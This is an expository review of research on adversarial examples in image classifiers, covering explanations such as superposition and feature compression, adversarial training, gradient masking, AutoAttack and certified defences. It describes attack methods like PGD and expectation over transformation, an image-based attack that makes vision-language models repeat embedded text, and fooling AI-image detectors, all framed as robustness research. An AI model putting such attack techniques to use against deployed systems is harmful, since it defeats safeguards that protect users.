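A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each feature the network uses, such as "fur" or "wheel", corresponds to a direction in that space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as few features are present at once.

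The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, a later layer that reads feature $j$ gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j) .$$

The sum is the interference from all the other features. One hundred directions in 20 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.2. Suppose every overlap is 0.2 or −0.2. An ordinary input with three other features at strength 1 then changes the reading by at most 0.6, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores disturbances of this size. An attacker who shifts all 99 other features by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, changes the reading by a further 0.99, even though the L2 norm of the shift is only 0.5.

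Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small model trained to compress 100 input features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Models trained on rarer features used more superposition. They were also more vulnerable to an L2 perturbation of 10% of the average input norm, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition in these models, and the ordinary models had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. In this toy setting, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

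Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features at a time, and its errors should be larger when more features share the layer. The errors were smaller for the more robust classifiers. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if the attack works by activating many interfering features, but FGSM raised it only to 128.

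Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition. Robust networks might have smaller errors because their activations vary along fewer directions, which could make the activations easier for an autoencoder to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than superposition. They also had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so their ResNet18 results do not show that superposition makes the network vulnerable.

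*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose correct answer can be recomputed after any perturbation. Each input is a list of numbers, every number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. When a small network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, attackers could make it err without changing the correct label. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size all failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

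PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best perturbation calculated from the overlaps. This close match is expected, because the network is linear and PGD will find the best direction for almost any linear network. The transfer results are more informative. Between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, perturbations transferred 5% of the time when the input features were independent. When certain features occurred together, different networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%.

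Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would change the logits of classes other than its source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The attacks still worked, but they mainly affected the source and target classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they have not shown that it is necessary. They controlled only the last layer, so interference in earlier layers or something else could have caused the remaining vulnerability.

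### Very large class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, a set they call the class's perceptual manifold. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. To a person, nearly all the samples from an ordinary network still look like noise.

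They measured the region's effective dimension with the participation ratio. If the samples vary by $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along perpendicular directions, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs in a class, it was about 10, and a second method based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. The difference was greater on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

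If a region extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified region, a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. The first term is the distance in directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second is the remaining distance in the directions that it does cover.

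With $D = 3{,}072$ and radii spread evenly from 6 to 30, $R \approx 19.3$. For $d = 20$, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509. The second is zero because $\sqrt{20/6} \approx 1.8$ is less than $R$. The distance is therefore about 22.6, the same as between two random images. For $d = 3{,}060$, the first term is 2 and the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2 \approx 11$, so the distance is about 3.6.

Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of about 7, for an ellipsoid of full dimension. The formula gives a smaller value because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and does not account for how narrow some of the axes are. Both distances are far below 22.6 but above 1.74, the largest L2 norm that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The toy model shows how distance falls as dimension rises, but it does not by itself explain why attacks succeed at that budget.

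The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and random noise was farther from those regions. Real photographs were slightly closer than noise, but their distance also increased with robustness. The most robust networks also produced a few recognisable samples. One with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a horse, a dog and a deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

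The two correlations are less independent than they look. All the samples began as noise, which varies in every direction. If a short step is enough to make a network confident, its samples remain almost pure noise and have a very high participation ratio, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. The second method of measuring dimension does not remove this problem, because it used the same samples and gives only lower bounds for the networks.

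A network can also gain considerable robustness without low-dimensional regions. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its regions had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. Nobody trained any of the networks specifically to reduce this dimension, so lower dimension may be a result of robust training rather than the reason it works.

### Feature compression

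In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that a network bases its decision on a small part of the difference between two classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. This is their explanation for why networks tolerate so much less change than the best possible classifier does. They argue that the gap between random and computed perturbations cannot explain this fragility, because even the best classifier tolerates random changes better than computed ones. Their explanation builds on *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which also proposed that classifiers compress their inputs.

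Their simplest theorem concerns $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label and each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $d = 10{,}000$, any two points are about $\sqrt{2d} \approx 141$ apart. A classifier that outputs the label of the nearest point therefore tolerates any perturbation of these points up to half that distance, or about 71.

Suppose a linear network is trained until it gives each point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for every other. The weights for one label must be perpendicular to the 9,999 other points, which leaves only one possible direction. That label's own point has length about 100, but its component in that direction is typically about 1. The decision depends entirely on that component, so a perturbation whose size does not grow with $d$ can change the label. The network is roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ as robust as the best classifier.

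Gao and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear networks by comparing the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class with the path of an attacker who follows the gradient of $g$, the difference between the two classes' scores. Along the straight line, $g$ changes at a rate of $\|\nabla g\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the line and the gradient. Along the attacker's path, it changes at the full rate, $\|\nabla g\|$. If the two images are 20 apart and $\cos\theta$ averages 0.1, the attacker produces the same change in $g$ after a distance of only 2, as long as the gradient stays about the same size.

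Gao and colleagues tested their predictions on only nine real images, five handwritten 7s and four ImageNet photographs of English springers. For each image, they compared the predicted size of the perturbation needed with the smallest one their attacks found. For the digits, four predictions were within about 12% of the size found and the fifth was less than half of it. For the dogs, two were within about 20%, one was about a third too small, and one was less than half the size found.

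The comparison also requires a best possible classifier, which nobody knows for photographs. For the digits, the researchers turned each 7 into a 1 by erasing part of it. For the dogs, they used the closest photograph of an Afghan hound, but the smallest change that would really turn one breed into the other could be quite different.

The angle argument is also incomplete. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so we would expect a small cosine unless training aligned the gradient with the difference between the classes. Gao and colleagues show why exact fitting prevents this alignment in their linear examples, but they have no equivalent result for a network trained on photographs. They leave more general data, networks and training methods to future work. The more cautious title of a shorter version of the paper, *Feature Compression May Be the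 Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues), fits the evidence better.

### Network design and input dimension

A convolutional network can be sensitive to small perturbations even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the answer of a two-class network with random weights. For an input $x$ with $d$ values, most of them not close to zero, the length of the step is at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so this bound is about 1/388 of the image's norm, times a constant that depends on the network. In general, no attack can succeed with a much smaller perturbation, because even a random linear classifier requires one of this order.

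The proof combines three facts about random networks. The output is probably no larger than some constant $a$, its gradient probably has a norm of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3$, which is enough to reverse its sign.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the number of channels (the values stored at each position) shrinks by at least a constant factor from layer to layer, and that the image has enough positions. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the common rectified linear unit, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. The most important assumption is that the weights are random. An untrained network's output is small for every image, so the margin to overcome is small,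 but training enlarges it. The theorem shows that a network can be fragile without learned features or superposition of learned concepts, but it does not show that a trained network must be fragile.

An older result, by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, appears to make vulnerability unavoidable in high dimensions. Suppose that images have $n$ values between 0 and 1, that the classifier assigns a class less than half of all possible images, and that the probability density of that class never exceeds $U$. Then the probability that an image of the class is already misclassified, or becomes so after a perturbation with a mean squared change of at most $\gamma$ per value, is at least

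$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}} .$$

If $U$ stays bounded, this approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however small $\gamma$ is. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked that assumption on three image collections and found that it fails. They enclosed each class in a box and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the space. The density must then reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$, which at 32 × 32 is about $e^{2458}$. With $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, the factor $e^{-\pi n\gamma}$ is about 0.4, too large to offset that density, so the lower bound is far below zero and uninformative.

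The values of $\lambda$ are rough because the researchers had to enlarge each class with altered copies of its images, but the shortfall is so large that errors in $\lambda$ hardly matter. Shafahi's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a robust classifier for real photographs.

By one measure, attacks became easier in practice as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three image collections, four network designs, four training or defence methods and four resolutions. They found the smallest mean squared change that let PGD fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table converts three of their results for the seed photographs into the typical change per value and the L2 norm of the whole perturbation.

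| Network | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 norm, 64 × 64 | L2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 0.34/255 | 0.11/255 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| EfficientNet, JPEG compression | 1.4/255 | 0.66/255 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.6/255 | 1.2/255 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The change per value fell in each case, but the L2 norm rose, so the decision boundary did not move closer in straight-line distance. As in the linear argument, a larger image lets the attacker spread a perturbation of similar or somewhat greater length over 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

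### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. The training images may contain fragile features, the network may store them in superposition, and its decision may depend on only part of the difference between two classes. Any of these could leave every class region close to every image, so the large size of the regions may be more a description of the vulnerability than an explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that perturbations toward a chosen class needed only modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, as we would expect if every region is nearby.

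Superposition and feature compression are especially close, since both make the decision depend on too few directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, links the two by showing that networks whose weights are easy to compress can develop a few highly sensitive directions, which an attacker can use.

The experiment with mislabelled images fits more than one explanation. Ilyas and colleagues take it as proof that the perturbations contain predictive features of the images. Gorton and Lewis reply that a perturbation could activate a mixture of useful but interfering features, and that a new network trained on it would then learn something about those features.

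Researchers disagree about whether to remove fragile features from training images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, removing them should make a network more robust. Gao and colleagues object that a fragile feature may be one component of a larger, robust difference between classes. In their linear example, the network uses only one direction, which is part of the difference that the best classifier uses. Deleting that direction would discard useful information, and the remedy would be to make the network use the rest of the difference as well.

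Fragile patterns in the data and superposition have each proved unnecessary for vulnerability in at least one toy experiment. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, the network was vulnerable even though the inputs contained only direct evidence for the classes. Gao and colleagues found reduced robustness in linear networks with 3,000 hidden units for only 12 input values, which a shortage of dimensions cannot explain. These results may not carry over to photographs.

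To tell the causes apart on photographs, researchers could train four groups of networks to the same clean accuracy, without adversarial training. Two groups would learn from ordinary photographs and two from photographs with fragile features removed, and one group in each pair would have much less superposition. If robust accuracy rose only with the cleaned photographs, fragile features would be the main cause. If it rose whenever superposition fell, even on ordinary photographs, interference would be the main cause. If all four groups stayed vulnerable, feature compression would become the leading candidate, and researchers could test it by training networks to align their gradients with the differences between classes.

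Neither half of this experiment is possible yet. Crawford and colleagues found that the cleaned training sets still contain fragile features, and nobody can set the amount of superposition throughout a real network. The class-region explanation may be easier to test, because researchers could penalize the regions' dimension during ordinary training. If the dimension fell and the network remained just as easy to fool, high dimension would be a symptom of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

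## Training and testing classifiers with adversarial perturbations

Researchers can make a network less sensitive to perturbations without first establishing why it is sensitive. The standard method, adversarial training, has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75% for perturbations of size 8/255, but it requires a lot of computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Gains in robustness are hard to measure because some defences only make harmful perturbations harder to find.

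### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] .$$

The attacker chooses a perturbation to maximize the loss (the inner problem), and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimize that maximum (the outer problem). If the maximum loss for an image were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could change the predicted label. Trainers can't compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they use the worst perturbation that a short attack finds, which doesn't provide the same guarantee.

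Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images and add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD, the iterative gradient attack, with a step size of 2/255.
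3. Keep the perturbations fixed, run the perturbed images through the network and compute the loss for the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Training on each batch changes the network's weights slightly, so the next batch needs perturbations computed for the new weights. Training on a fixed set of perturbed images would make the network robust only to those images.

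Bartoldson and colleagues also used a popular variant of the loss, TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds the loss on the clean image to $\beta$ times a measure of how much the perturbation changes the network's probabilities. A larger $\beta$ usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but only up to a point. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 70.7%.

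### Why it widens margins

In the earlier example, a photograph of a robin had a margin of 4. Its loss is then only about 0.02, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. The best perturbation at 8/255 lowers the margin by 4.7, to −0.7, and raises the loss to 1.1. Adversarial training works on this second figure. For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss it minimizes is exactly

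$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(M(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\right)}\Big) .$$

Training has to increase the margin relative to $\sum_i|w_i|$, for example by shrinking the weights on pixel values that contribute little to the margin but still let the attacker lower it. This ratio is the L∞ distance from the image to the decision boundary, so increasing it moves the boundary away from the image. Doubling all the weights would not help, because the margin would rise to 8 but the attacker could then lower it by 9.4, leaving −1.4.

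Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be larger to resist adversarial perturbations than to classify ordinary images. Its decision boundary has to avoid a whole region around every image, and such a boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### The cost of training

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten attack steps make a training step take nine times as much compute. A rough count gives a similar figure, assuming that a forward pass, passing gradients back through the layers, and computing the gradients of the weights each take one unit of compute. An ordinary training step takes three units. Each attack step takes two, because it doesn't need the weights' gradients, so ten take 20. TRADES then processes both the clean and the perturbed image, which takes another six. The total is 26 units, almost nine times the ordinary three.

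Training on single-step FGSM perturbations takes much less compute, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to PGD described earlier. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong single-step method that failed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a small network. The only better method in the comparison used several attack steps and several times as much compute.

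### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves harmful perturbations in place but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. Suppose the owner of the robin classifier multiplies both logits by 100. The decision boundary stays where it was, but the margin is now 400, and the computer rounds the probability of "robin" to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss, $-(1-p)\,w$, is then zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. An attacker who uses the gradient of the margin instead will fool the classifier as easily as before.

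The rounding step in JPEG compression masks gradients in a similar way. Other defenses randomly change the image or the network, so the gradient differs on every run. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Masked gradients have misled many researchers. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences that relied on masked gradients, all from a single 2018 conference. A more recent case is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it before classification. Its robustness fell sharply once attackers computed the gradients and sampled the noise correctly. Even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

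If a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box test may be overstating the network's robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network whose units act as coupled oscillators, which start in random states and are each pulled towards their neighbours. Without any adversarial training, it scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a white-box test that averages over the randomness. As expected, accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, and a black-box attack that queries the network's scores did less damage, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. But perturbations computed on a different network, a ResNet-50, reduced it to 70.59%, below the white-box result.

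A white-box attacker could have used those same perturbations, so the white-box test overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least six percentage points. The true figure is at most 70.59%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower it further. An accuracy of 70.59% would still be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial training. However, changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four cut the score to 0.03%, and no theory yet predicts which settings work.

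### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Researchers used to choose and tune the attacks against their own defences, which made it easy to choose a weak one. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove that choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks, which run with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raises the usual loss.
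- A second Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong classes and uses a loss based on differences between logits.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack is black-box. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The second attack's loss avoids the problem caused by multiplying the logits. In its basic form, it divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The result is 2/3 both for logits of 4, 2 and 1 and for logits of 400, 200 and 100.

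Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had found, often by more than ten percentage points. The errors could be much larger. In 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, listed one published defence with 93.79% clean accuracy but only 0.26% robust accuracy. Another had 0.00% robust accuracy, the same as an ordinary network, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%.

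A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. In their checklist, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to design adaptive attacks, try several kinds of attack and confirm that each one has run long enough. RobustBench instead restricts the models it accepts, excluding, for example, classifiers with zero gradients. AutoAttack can still miss perturbations on ordinary-looking models. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

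### The best results so far

Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four tests. The last column gives the average drop in clean accuracy across all the robust models in each test, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss for similar designs |
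|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column better estimates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have stronger designs. The estimate is only approximate for the two CIFAR collections, because Bunzel could not find published results for many of the exact designs and used a closely related design for 94 of the 184 matched models.

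All four leading models use a technique from Sajjad Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their average with the average itself. If a value averages 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.1, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2, so a perturbation that only shifts the value within that range does not affect later layers.

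The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, but later work has not clearly beaten the CIFAR-10 record. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy with a large vision transformer, 0.3 points below the record. Its clean accuracy is 95.76%, about two points higher, so many users would prefer it. The oscillator network's 76.63% comes from a different test, and the network does not maintain that accuracy against the transferred perturbations.

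Each of these scores also covers only one kind of perturbation. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

### More data and computing power

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 has come from generated training images. The dataset has only 50,000 real training images, and an adversarially trained network overfits them. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with different mixtures of real images and 50 million images from a diffusion model. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.9% with real images alone to 73.8% with 90% generated images, and accuracy on clean images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

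Larger models and longer training also help. In the same study, a transformer trained for the equivalent of 2,000 passes through the original dataset scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. Tripling the training time raised this to 72.52%, and the larger model reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this can go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the adversarial loss to a formula. For perfect data, it is

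$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. The formula helped them choose a more efficient balance of size and data, and their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 300 million different generated images. It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about a billion times as much computation as that network did, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024.

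To investigate a possible ceiling, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the best network. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If people would correctly label all the test images outside the 2,629, their accuracy on the full perturbed set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

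These images support the argument that 100% is the wrong target, because perturbations at 8/255 can change what a 32 × 32 picture appears to show, especially when an attacker computes them on a robust network. But the perturbations did not cause all the human errors. The three people were about 25 points less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean originals, which implies that they also mislabelled roughly one in nine of the originals. Images that were already hard could therefore account for about a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The 90% ceiling is also extrapolated a long way from networks that scored in the low seventies or below, so its close match with the human figure may be partly coincidence.

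Scaling up ordinary training is not a substitute for adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about three points in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a drop of about 13 points. The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, so these results are weak evidence about small computed perturbations.

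Using more computing power after training, by having a vision-language model reason at length before answering, can also improve robustness. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that this helped mainly when the model's image encoder was already somewhat robust. One experiment used PGD at 16/255 to try to make models repeat text in an image, and added an instruction to ignore that text. The instruction made the attack much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training. It made almost no difference for a moderately robust model, and the attack still succeeded against an ordinary one.

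### A guarantee from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a network fails on an image, but not that the network is safe. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established in 2019, can prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm changes the label. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of each copy, classifies them all, and takes the most common label as the answer.

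Suppose the classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "robin", with $p$ above one half, and an attacker adds a perturbation of L2 norm $r$. Let $t$ be a noisy copy's displacement from the original image in the direction of the perturbation. Before the attack, $t$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack moves the mean to $r$ and changes nothing in the perpendicular directions. Copies with a low $t$ become rarer, and the lower $t$ is, the greater the relative drop.

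The worst case for the defender is therefore a classifier that answers "robin" only for the copies with the lowest $t$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, these are the copies with $t \le \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the attack, their share is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)-r}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) .$$

"Robin" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which requires the expression in brackets to be positive. The label is therefore safe for every perturbation with

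$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the inverse normal is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.32. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends the radius to 0.58, which covers the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. No future attack can change the classifier's label within this radius, whether that label is right or wrong.

The defender also has to estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2$\sigma$, or 1.6 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, slightly more than this radius, and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour image. More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to classify, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the brightness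 range.

### Noise and a filter before the classifier

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, also add Gaussian noise, but they classify only one noisy copy. This takes much less computation but gives no guarantee. After adding the noise, they smooth the image several times with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. A pixel with brightness 100 next to one at 104 and one at 200 mixes mostly with the 104, so grain fades while edges stay sharp.

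They argue that the two steps, adding noise and filtering, stop different perturbations. Noise is likely to move an image back across the boundary if the region of wrong answers is thin, while the filter works best if that region is far from the original image. The table shows the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, under L∞ attacks at about 8/255. The attacks in the last column use EoT to average over the noise.

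| Preprocessing | Clean | L∞ attack | L∞ attack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

The two steps gain more together than separately, even in the last column. But their combined accuracy halves when the attack averages over the noise, so much of the apparent robustness came from the noise disrupting the attack.

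Adding the preprocessor to a large adversarially trained network gave 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues had reached. Under the version of AutoAttack that accounts for randomness, accuracy was 73.00%, slightly below their result, and clean accuracy was 90.12% compared with their 93.68%. Stalder and colleagues used only about 35% of the training computation, so the results are better evidence that the preprocessor reduces computation than that it sets a new record. They suspect that gradient masking explains part of the gain, particularly at large budgets, but some improvement remained under an attack they designed to get around the preprocessor.

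### Protecting an image in advance

A defender who has the image before the attacker does can use the same mathematics to compute a small change that lowers the loss instead of raising it, which increases the margin. In the robin example, a change of 4/255 per value raises the margin from 4 to about 6.4. An attack at 8/255 then lowers the margin by 4.7, to about 1.6, so the label does not change.

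Earlier methods of this kind needed a trained classifier, as well as either a slow search or a second network. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, found that ordinary sharpening also works. For each pixel value, their filter adds up the differences from the eight neighbouring values, multiplies the total by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the value, so flat areas do not change. If a value of 120 has eight neighbours at 110, the total is 80, and a strength of 0.15 raises the value to 132.

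Liang and Pun sharpened photographs at that strength and then attacked them at 10/255, using perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. Seventeen other networks averaged 56.0% accuracy, compared with 41.3% without sharpening. They explain that networks rely heavily on texture, so stronger texture moves an image further from the decision boundary. The comparison favors the defender in one respect, because the attacker's budget counts only changes to the sharpened image, and sharpening can change a value by more than ten brightness levels, as it does in the example.

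Sharpening pictures in advance helps when a camera or medical scanner sends them over a network where somebody might tamper with them. It doesn't help a moderation filter, because the attacker supplies the picture.

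## Testing and retraining AI-image detectors with adversarial perturbations

Someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph can perturb it to fool AI-image detectors, and most then fail completely. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, ran PGD at 8/255 against twenty detectors, and none kept more than 1.75% accuracy. Adversarial training helps considerably on pictures that resemble the training images, but much less on others.

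### Why detectors are easy to fool

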